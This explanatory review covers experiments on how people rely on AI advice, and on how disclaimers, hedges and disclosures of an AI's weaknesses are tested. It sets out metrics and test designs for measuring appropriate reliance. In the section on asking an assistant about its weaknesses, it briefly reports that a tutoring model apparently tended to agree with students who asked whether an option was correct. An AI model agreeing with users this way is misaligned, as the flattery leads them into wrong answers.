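| What people saw | Switched to correct advice | Did not switch to wrong advice |
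|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 44% |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Advice that implied the answer | 58% | 63% |

People in all three intervention groups resisted wrong advice more often, although the disclaimer's effect was borderline (p = 0.05). Those who saw highlighting or an implied answer also seem to have rejected more correct advice, but these differences weren't significant. The researchers measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio (p = 0.04), and only on the logic questions. They compared the ratio 12 times across the two tasks, so one result at that level could easily be due to chance. No intervention significantly changed people's final accuracy.

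How the interventions in this table compare with plain advice depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in half of all disagreements, people make the better choice 55% of the time with plain advice, 57% with highlighting and 60.5% with implied answers. If it were right in 90% of disagreements and people behaved the same way, those figures would be 64%, 53% and 58.5%. An intervention that helps in a test with a poor AI can therefore lead to worse choices when people use a good one. The disclaimer would still improve on plain advice, at 69.5%, but only if its apparent effect on correct advice is real.

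Other evidence on disclaimers is less favourable. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. They cite a study by Kıyak and colleagues in which ChatGPT's standard warning did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. They see more promise in telling people where an AI tends to fail. Their main evidence is an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. They say this information improved appropriate reliance in all three tasks, but the only clear improvement on the groups named as weak spots was for woodpeckers. They also point out that no study in their review compared different subject areas within one experiment. This gap is important for general-purpose assistants because they cover every subject.

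### Doubt in the assistant's own words

An assistant can also express doubt about a particular answer in ordinary language. The best-known test is *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Some had no AI. The rest saw AI answers, half of them wrong, based on those of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Everyone could look things up online.

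Some people saw answers of which half began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw an impersonal hedge instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
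|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges: plain answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person hedges: hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges: plain answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal hedges: hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Overall, people who saw first-person hedges were right 72.8% of the time, significantly more often than people whose AI never hedged (63.9%). Impersonal hedges had a smaller, non-significant effect. But people without any AI did at least as well, at 74.2%, so the hedges only offset the harm from using a bad AI.

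Random hedges helped partly because people could check the answers. They were more likely to search the internet after a first-person hedge, and a search could correct a wrong answer without undermining a right one. First-person hedges may also have made people more careful in general, as a general warning would, since people did better when the AI's answer was wrong even if it carried no hedge.

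A first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. At those rates, hedging a given kind of answer helps overall only if the AI gets that kind right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but they suggest that an assistant that is right 95% of the time shouldn't hedge every answer.

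Hedges are nevertheless common. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and users' next messages from 2023 to 2025. Their software detected uncertain wording in 62% of Grok's answers. Hedges can't do much to help users identify doubtful answers when most answers contain them.

Across the four chatbots in the data, users rarely responded differently to hedged answers. After uncertain wording, they were about 10% more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation, relative to carrying on, and about 4% more likely to dispute the answer. These associations don't show that hedging caused the differences, because assistants may hedge more on questions that users would have checked anyway. The records also don't show whether users checked the answers elsewhere.

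The explanation and links that accompany a hedge may matter as much as its wording. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that an explanation made people more likely to rely on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources made them less likely to rely on wrong answers. A developer who wants users to act on a hedge should therefore put a relevant link beside it. In Biswas and Lin's data, 32% of answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address, although the saved records may be missing some links.

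### Asking an assistant about its weaknesses

A user can also ask an assistant what it does badly. A useful reply would match the results of careful tests, but a reply can be fluent and modest without matching them.

In both disclaimer experiments, the researchers prompted a language model to state its own limitations, and the resulting disclaimer included a warning that the model might not know enough about the user's context. Missing context wasn't the problem in either experiment. In the classroom experiment, one question had "None of these" as an option, and the researchers suspect that the tutor tended to agree with students who asked whether a particular option was correct. In the experiment with logic questions, the researchers had generated wrong advice on purpose.

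Students would have learned more from the warning "Don't ask the tutor whether an option is right, because it tends to agree with you." It describes a situation where the tutor is unreliable, which students could recognise and avoid. The warning comes from people who read the conversations afterwards, not from the model's description of itself.

Doubting a single answer is also a different skill from identifying a weak subject area. In 2024, Kim and colleagues cited several studies in which models' expressions of confidence matched their accuracy poorly. Blanchard and colleagues describe how the gap between users' confidence and a model's accuracy narrowed when researchers made the model's explanations reflect its internal confidence. The model's internal confidence evidently held useful information that its usual wording left out. But those explanations expressed confidence in individual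 answers. A model could express doubt about the geometry answers it is likely to get wrong and still be unable to warn a user beforehand that geometry is one of its weak subjects.

None of these studies asked models to list their failure conditions and checked the lists against test results, so we don't know whether such lists would be accurate. A simple check would be for a developer to ask the assistant to predict its accuracy on 20 kinds of task, then compare each prediction with its measured accuracy. Predicting 90% for every task wouldn't help users see where the assistant is less reliable, even if that were right on average.

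A safer approach is to start from errors the developer has already found. A language model can help describe them, as in Stringham and colleagues' tests, and the developer can put the checked descriptions into the system prompt. When users ask about its weaknesses, the assistant could then repeat measured results instead of guessing. The developer would have to test whether it repeats them accurately.

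### Expectations that carry over between tasks

Most users will never ask an assistant how reliable it is, and will form their expectations from whatever they last used it for. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how far those expectations carry over from one task to another. Its 240 participants used one simulated assistant for three tasks in varying order. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. In each of a task's ten rounds, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then learned the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

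People's estimates of the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. When their final estimate for one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next was about 3 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions believing that the AI was 80% accurate would therefore start the grammar task with an estimate about 15 points higher than if they had finished the picture questions at 30%. Once the researchers took these final estimates into account, the AI's real accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference.

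Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same system did all three, and poor grammar could be a reasonable sign of weakness elsewhere. Some people may also be optimistic about AI on every task, which would make their estimates correlate even if they learned nothing from one task about the next. Either way, users bring expectations to a new task, and those expectations may be badly wrong.

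They were also slow to correct those expectations within a task. The researchers compared each change in a person's estimate with the change that Bayes' rule would recommend:

recommended change = (x − b) ÷ (S + t)

Here x is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the estimate from Bayes' rule before that round, and t is the number of rounds so far. S is the number of earlier cases that the person's starting belief is worth. The researchers worked it out by asking people how a right or wrong answer would change their minds. Suppose someone starts at 70%, with a belief worth nine cases, and sees the AI make a mistake in the first round. Under Bayes' rule, their estimate should fall by 0.70 ÷ 10, to 63%. People moved about half as far as they should have under the rule, which would leave this person at about 66%.

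These participants saw the right answer every time, which most chatbot users don't. A disclosure is likely to help those users most when it corrects an expectation they carried over from a task the assistant does well.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Unexpected errors might also change how much people rely on an assistant. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more than failures on hard ones. Their 577 participants watched a simulated AI tool produce ten diagrams from written instructions. It got one, three or five of them wrong, and these were either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

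Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and earned 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.16).

The number of errors affected bids less than it should have. When success pays 50 cents, a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents an attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents. The difference is 20 cents, but average bids differed by only 6 cents. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so they may have allowed for their own mistakes when bidding. Still, people who had seen a good tool seem to have undervalued it the most.

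The average bid can't show whether people learned the pattern. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid high for complex ones and low for simple ones, yet have the same average as someone who noticed nothing. The relevant measure for a condition-specific disclosure is the difference between bids for complex diagrams and bids for simple ones.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends on how clearly people see what a tool can do and on whether its errors match their expectations. People don't expect a calculator to hold a conversation, so they still rely on it for arithmetic even though it can't. If this is right, developers should describe even a strange weakness clearly enough for people to work around it.

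A good time for a disclosure is when a user starts a new kind of task. In *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (2023), Willison proposed showing short tips inside the chat and pointed out that developers could add new ones without changing the model. That July, he noticed that Claude had begun to display some, including one next to an answer Claude had made up. These tips work like the notes in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, except that software has to recognise from the user's message when a tip applies, so it will miss some requests and flag others wrongly.

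### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

All these disclosures must overcome people's strong tendency to accept whatever answer is available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

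The table shows how often people declined to answer in four of the experiments. Where money was at stake, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| How the AI's answers appeared | Money at stake? | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request, live | No | 36% | 6% |
| On request, recorded | No | 44% | 3% |
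| On request, recorded | No | 32% | 2% |
| On request, recorded | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Across the experiments that measured accuracy, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it. Some people with AI must therefore have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. In the experiment that also measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

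Payment made people more careful, but those with AI were still not nearly careful enough. In the experiment where the answers appeared on request and every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, people with AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got about 76% wrong. They each lost about 36 cents over six questions, while people without AI, who got 27% right and declined 41%, lost about 3 cents.

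These experiments did not test any disclosure, condition-specific or otherwise. Participants read nothing about how often the AI was wrong or on which questions. Marcoccia and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether teaching people when language models fail would make them more willing to say "I don't know". The AI was also wrong almost every time, so the results don't show how people would behave with one that is usually right.

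The weakness is specific to the model. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others. A warning about films that suited Step 3.5 Flash could lead users of those models to reject correct answers.

A developer could add the line "This assistant is usually wrong about small visual details in films" to Step 3.5 Flash and measure how many people decline to answer. The usual advice to rely on your own judgement isn't much help to someone who has never seen the film. Under the payment rule in these experiments, people could expect to gain money by answering only if they were more than 50% sure of being right, so a better disclosure might add, "If you don't remember the scene, leave the answer blank."

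## Testing whether a disclosure improved reliance

A developer who has written a disclosure still has to find out whether people make better decisions after reading it. If it names a condition where people do better than the AI, they should follow the AI less often inside that condition and at least as often everywhere else. A test could run as follows:

1. Before collecting data, write down which comparison will decide whether the disclosure worked.
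2. Choose cases with known answers from inside and outside the condition, and record the AI's real output on each.
3. Ask some people to answer the cases without the AI, to check that they beat it inside the condition.
4. Randomly assign other people to see the disclosure or not, and give everyone the same cases and outputs.
5. For each decision, record whether the condition applied, whether the AI was right and whether the person followed it.
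6. Compare how often each group followed right and wrong advice, inside and outside the condition, and how often its final answers were right.
7. Weight the results by how common each kind of case is in real work.

### Four following rates

Suppose people make 400 decisions, each with two possible answers, so overriding the AI means giving the opposite answer. The AI is right on 285 of the 300 cases that don't meet the condition and on 35 of the 100 that do. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that people follow right and wrong advice at the same rate within each group.

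The middle columns show how many times people follow the AI.

| How often people follow the AI | Outside, AI right (285) | Outside, AI wrong (15) | Inside, AI right (35) | Inside, AI wrong (65) | Average rate of following | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% everywhere | 228 | 12 | 28 | 52 | 80% | 68% |
| 95% outside, 30% inside | 270.8 | 14.3 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 78.75% | 82% |
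| 60% everywhere | 171 | 9 | 21 | 39 | 60% | 56% |

People who sort cases by the condition follow the AI about as often as people who follow 80% of its advice regardless of the condition, but their accuracy is 14 points higher. A developer who looked only at how often people follow the AI on average would conclude that the disclosure had almost no effect.

The last row shows blanket distrust. These people follow wrong advice inside the condition 39 times instead of 52, but they also reject 64 more right answers, and their accuracy falls by 12 points. A test that counted only the wrong advice they followed inside the condition would show an improvement.

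Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the formula behind these results. If people follow a share A of the advice without telling right from wrong, and the AI is right with probability a, then:

accuracy = A × a + (1 − A) × (1 − a)

Schoeffer and colleagues consider only AIs that are right more than half the time, so following more of their advice always improves accuracy. Following the advice 10 percentage points more often raises accuracy by 9 points outside the condition, but lowers it by 3 points inside the condition, where the AI is right 35% of the time.

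Real people may do better than the formula predicts, because a warning can prompt them to check the answer, as it seems to have done with the woodpeckers. Suppose that, within the condition, people follow 28 of the AI's 35 right answers and only 13 of its 65 wrong ones. They get 80 of the 100 cases right, whereas they would get about 53 right if they followed the AI on 41 cases chosen at random. A developer can detect this checking only by recording, within the condition, how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

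### What trust ratings and averages leave out

A questionnaire can't replace these counts. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI (r = 0.425). That link is stronger than in the meta-analysis Pharmer and colleagues cite, where trust didn't reliably predict dependence. But even a questionnaire that perfectly predicted how often people followed the AI wouldn't show whether they followed it in the right cases.

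Final accuracy is more useful, but opposite changes in behaviour can raise it by the same amount. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who follow half its advice at random, which makes them right half the time. Two interventions each raise their accuracy to 60%. One lowers the share of advice they follow to 30%, all of it correct. The other raises that share to 90%, but all the advice they still reject is correct.

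An unchanged average can also hide a benefit. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to check complex factual claims with an AI. Working through the AI's intermediate steps didn't improve overall results compared with judging each claim in one go, but it helped when the AI's advice was misleading. The researchers warn that working through the steps can also lead people to reject good advice.

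When an AI is usually right, people can raise their share of appropriate decisions by following its advice more often, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387), so the increases aren't evidence that people became better at telling the two apart.

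The developer should similarly test directly whether the disclosure had a larger effect on how often people followed the AI inside the condition than outside it. A significant drop inside and a non-significant drop outside don't establish this, because the two drops could be nearly the same size.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

If people answer each case before they see the AI's advice, a researcher can also measure how they handle disagreements. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures for this:

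relative AI reliance = times people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ cases where they were first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times people kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ cases where they were first right and the AI was wrong

Both measures range from 0 to 1. They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given that answer anyway.

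Schemmer and colleagues used the measures in an experiment with 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the AI's label after giving their own answer. Half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI.

| | Label only | Label and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
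| Trust, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Relative AI reliance rose (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance and trust hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the highlighting reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow more advice.

They also take the 72% in the label-only group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the figures don't support this. Keeping 72% of right answers against wrong advice means giving up 28%, which is close to the 30% rate at which this group switched to right advice. The group therefore barely distinguished between right and wrong advice, and its relative self-reliance was high because people seldom changed their minds. With highlighting, people switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, a modest gap.

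Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance should be read together, because someone who never switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. This looks more like a general shift towards following the AI than an improvement in telling its correct advice from its incorrect advice.

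*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates the two with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell a signal from noise. Let H be the share of right advice that people follow and F the share of wrong advice they follow. The standard formulas are:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often, and a negative c means they tend to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. In the example with 400 decisions, d′ is 0 for people who follow 80% or 60% of advice regardless of the condition, and about 1.4 for people who use the condition to decide which advice to follow.

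A bias toward accepting the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. But a change in bias can go unnoticed when accuracy stays about the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people reached similar accuracy with different designs, but decided on less evidence when the design was built around a recommendation. Developers should therefore report discrimination and bias separately.

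Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also have three limitations in disclosure tests. They combine cases from inside and outside the condition unless the researcher computes them separately for each. They exclude cases where the person and the AI first gave the same wrong answer, even though a warning might have led the person to look again. And people's scores depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, a way of scoring that Fok and Weld argue against, so even someone who uses a disclosure perfectly doesn't score 100%.

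Suppose people in the 400-decision example are right 70% of the time without the AI, both inside and outside the condition, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. Their best use of the disclosure would be to follow the AI on every case outside the condition and keep their own answers inside it. Their relative AI reliance would then be 89% and their relative self-reliance 81%. Developers should compare test results with figures like these instead of with 100%.

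### Following at the wrong rate or on the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues measure the same problem by its cost. They calculate reliance loss (following at the wrong rate) and discrimination loss (following on the wrong cases) from four quantities:

- R₀ is the accuracy from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is better.
- R is the best accuracy anyone could reach by choosing between the AI's answer and their own on each case.
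- Rᵐ is the best accuracy anyone could reach while following the AI as often as the participants did.
- B is the participants' actual accuracy.

The two losses are then:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

If the same people, who are right 70% of the time alone, followed the AI in a random 80% of disagreements, they would be right on 78% of cases. If they followed it equally often but chose the best cases, given the condition, they would be right on 84.75%. If they also followed it at the ideal rate, they would be right on 88.75%. Reliance loss therefore accounts for 4 of the 10.75 percentage points between their actual and ideal accuracy, and discrimination loss accounts for the other 6.75. Dividing by R − R₀, which is 8.75 points, gives losses of 0.46 and 0.77.

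This method can change the diagnosis of why people rely on an AI poorly. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the reduction came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations that help people tell when the AI will succeed, which is also the purpose of a condition-specific disclosure.

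The framework can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding a benefit. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI. The AI was so much more accurate than they were that an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also using their answers. In such a test, a disclosure can't improve much on blindly following the AI. Developers can check for this before the main test by estimating R and R₀ from the AI's outputs and the answers of people working alone.

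R is hard to estimate when every case is unique. With only one observation per case, an ideal decision-maker who learned from the data would appear to know every answer in advance. Guo and colleagues treat that decision-maker's result as an upper limit, and calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and checking the estimate on held-out data. For a disclosure test, a developer can calculate a simpler benchmark, the best result for someone who knows only the named condition.

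Researchers also can't tell from discrimination loss alone what caused it. People may misjudge how often the AI is right on a kind of case, which calls for better information about the AI. They may also misjudge how often they are right themselves, which calls for information about their own accuracy.

Asking people for a first answer, before they see the AI's advice, can also change how they use that advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered first had lower reliance loss, but slightly higher discrimination loss, than those who saw the advice immediately. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed collected a first answer, although many real tasks don't.

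If users normally see the AI's answer straight away, they should see it straight away in the test too. The developer then can't calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance, but can still compare the four rates at which users follow the AI. Some users will agree with the AI by coincidence, but random assignment makes this equally likely in every group.

### Separating relevance from length

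Even if people do better with a disclosure, the named condition may not be the reason. Any text about errors might make them more careful, and a longer text might seem more serious. A test with four groups can separate these explanations:

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | Nothing about errors |
| General warning | "The AI can make mistakes." |
| True condition | "The AI often mislabels reviews under 50 words." |
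| Irrelevant condition | "The AI often mislabels reviews posted at weekends." |

The last two statements have the same form and length. Their conditions should also cover the same share of cases and be equally easy to recognise, so the test should show the word count and the day beside every review. The only important difference is then whether the condition predicts the AI's errors.

Suppose people believe whichever statement they read, and follow the AI on 30% of the cases that meet the condition it describes and 95% of the rest. Each condition covers a quarter of the cases, and the AI is right on 80% of cases both at weekends and on weekdays. Both groups follow the AI on 78.75% of cases, but people who read the true condition are right on 82% of cases, compared with only 67% for people who read the irrelevant one about weekends. If the two groups instead improved equally over the group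 with no disclosure, extra care would explain the result better than knowledge of the condition.

The weekend statement is false, so researchers should correct it afterwards and use it only where mistakes do no harm. They could instead use a true statement, such as "The AI labels weekend reviews as well as any others", but this doesn't mention a failure, so it controls only for length and not for the effect of bad news. If researchers stage the AI's errors, they could also keep the wording identical by showing everyone the statement about short reviews. The AI would then fail on short reviews for half the participants and on weekend reviews for the other half.

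A brief search found no experiments that gave one group irrelevant information, though one may exist. Vicente and Matute compared warnings and accuracy figures with no information, but not with an irrelevant statement of similar length. Beggiato and Krems came closer, since some of their drivers read about problems that never occurred, but they did not include a group that received no description.

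In the nearest equivalent for explanations, Lai and Tan showed some people the AI's label with randomly highlighted words, which contained no information about the AI's reasoning. According to Guo and colleagues, these people were more accurate and accepted the AI's advice more often than those who saw only the label. Both measures were higher still with real highlighting. Part of an apparent benefit from extra information can therefore come from its mere presence, at least when the AI is much better than the people using it.

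Expectations can affect results even without a working AI. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people who believed that a fake AI was helping them performed better and responded faster, even when the researchers had told them it would perform poorly. If a study compares a disclosure only with a blank screen, expectations could therefore explain an improvement that seems to come from the disclosed information.

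### Sample size when errors are rare

When an AI is accurate, people have few chances to override a wrong answer. If a condition covers 5% of cases and the AI is wrong on 65% of those, only about 1 in 31 of all cases both meets the condition and gets a wrong answer. A participant would have to work through about 154 cases to see five such errors.

A test needs about 290 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% in how often people follow the AI on those errors, at the usual 5% significance level. Fifty-eight people making five such decisions each would not be enough, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.3, each group would need about 130 people. Cabrera and colleagues' groups had about 25. Testing whether the drop is larger inside the condition than outside it generally takes more decisions, because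 it compares two differences.

Researchers usually include extra AI errors so that they need fewer cases. Schemmer and colleagues used a real AI that was right on 86% of reviews, but they chose the 16 reviews in their test so that it was right on only half. This provides more data on errors, but the overall accuracy in such a test doesn't apply to normal work.

Testers can solve this by measuring accuracy separately inside and outside the condition, then weighting each result by how common those cases are in real use. In the 400-decision example, people who sorted by the condition were right on 82% of cases, slightly more than the AI's 80%. But if the condition covers 5% of real cases instead of 25%, the same behaviour would make them right on 89%, and they would do better by following the AI every time, which gives 92%.

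Weighting assumes that people would behave the same way with fewer errors, which may not be true. Anthis and colleagues found that people used an AI less after seeing more errors. A developer who has added many errors to a test should therefore follow it with a smaller test with the normal mix of cases.

### From the laboratory to real work

If participants learn the right answer after every case, those without the disclosure may discover the disclosed condition themselves. The test would then understate how useful the disclosure is to people who get no feedback. Schemmer and colleagues gave feedback on two practice reviews but not on the 16 main ones. This suits a task like the hotel moderator's, but a test for users who soon see the outcomes of their decisions should include feedback throughout.

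Feedback doesn't guarantee learning, though. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians decided whether to treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% for both groups, so the labels were worthless. Physicians found out after each decision whether the patient had recovered, but generally kept trusting the labels.

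The physicians' own choices may have hidden the error. If they treat fewer of the patients labelled barely sensitive, fewer of those patients will recover, which seems to confirm the label. A disclosure could break this cycle by telling physicians to compare only treated patients, but Vinas and colleagues didn't test one.

Professional training doesn't reliably prevent this mistake, which internet volunteers had also made in an earlier study. Expertise didn't prevent the shift towards less evidence in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* either. These findings give some reassurance about using paid online participants, as most researchers do. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used people without relevant expertise.

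But testing a disclosure on online participants can be misleading, because its value depends on how well people do without the AI. Suppose that, in the condition a disclosure warns about, the AI is right on 60% of cases, untrained participants on 50% and doctors on 80%. If the disclosure makes everyone use their own judgment there instead of following the AI, it lowers the participants' accuracy on those cases by 10 points and raises the doctors' by 20. A developer can use online participants to test whether people understand and remember the wording, but needs people with the intended users' skills to test whether the disclosure improves decisions.

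Seven of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI. Simulation lets researchers control exactly where the AI fails, but staged failures are often easier to describe than real ones. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, for example, almost all the errors fell within the named groups. Recorded outputs from the real AI are a better choice for a developer because they include the scattered errors that a stated condition doesn't cover.

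Most tests also last only one session, and Raees and Papangelis report that researchers have rarely studied how reliance changes over time. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people who see similar disclaimers repeatedly may stop noticing them, while others may take a disclaimer as a sign of self-awareness and trust the system more. Both effects are plausible, but testing the first requires a study that lasts weeks.

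A developer could ask the same people to return after two weeks of normal use and show the disclosure again to a randomly chosen half. If both halves still follow the AI less under the condition the disclosure describes, people have remembered it. If only the reminded half does, the disclosure needs to stay on the screen or reappear when it applies. If neither half does, people have stopped responding to it, and repeating the same words is unlikely to help.
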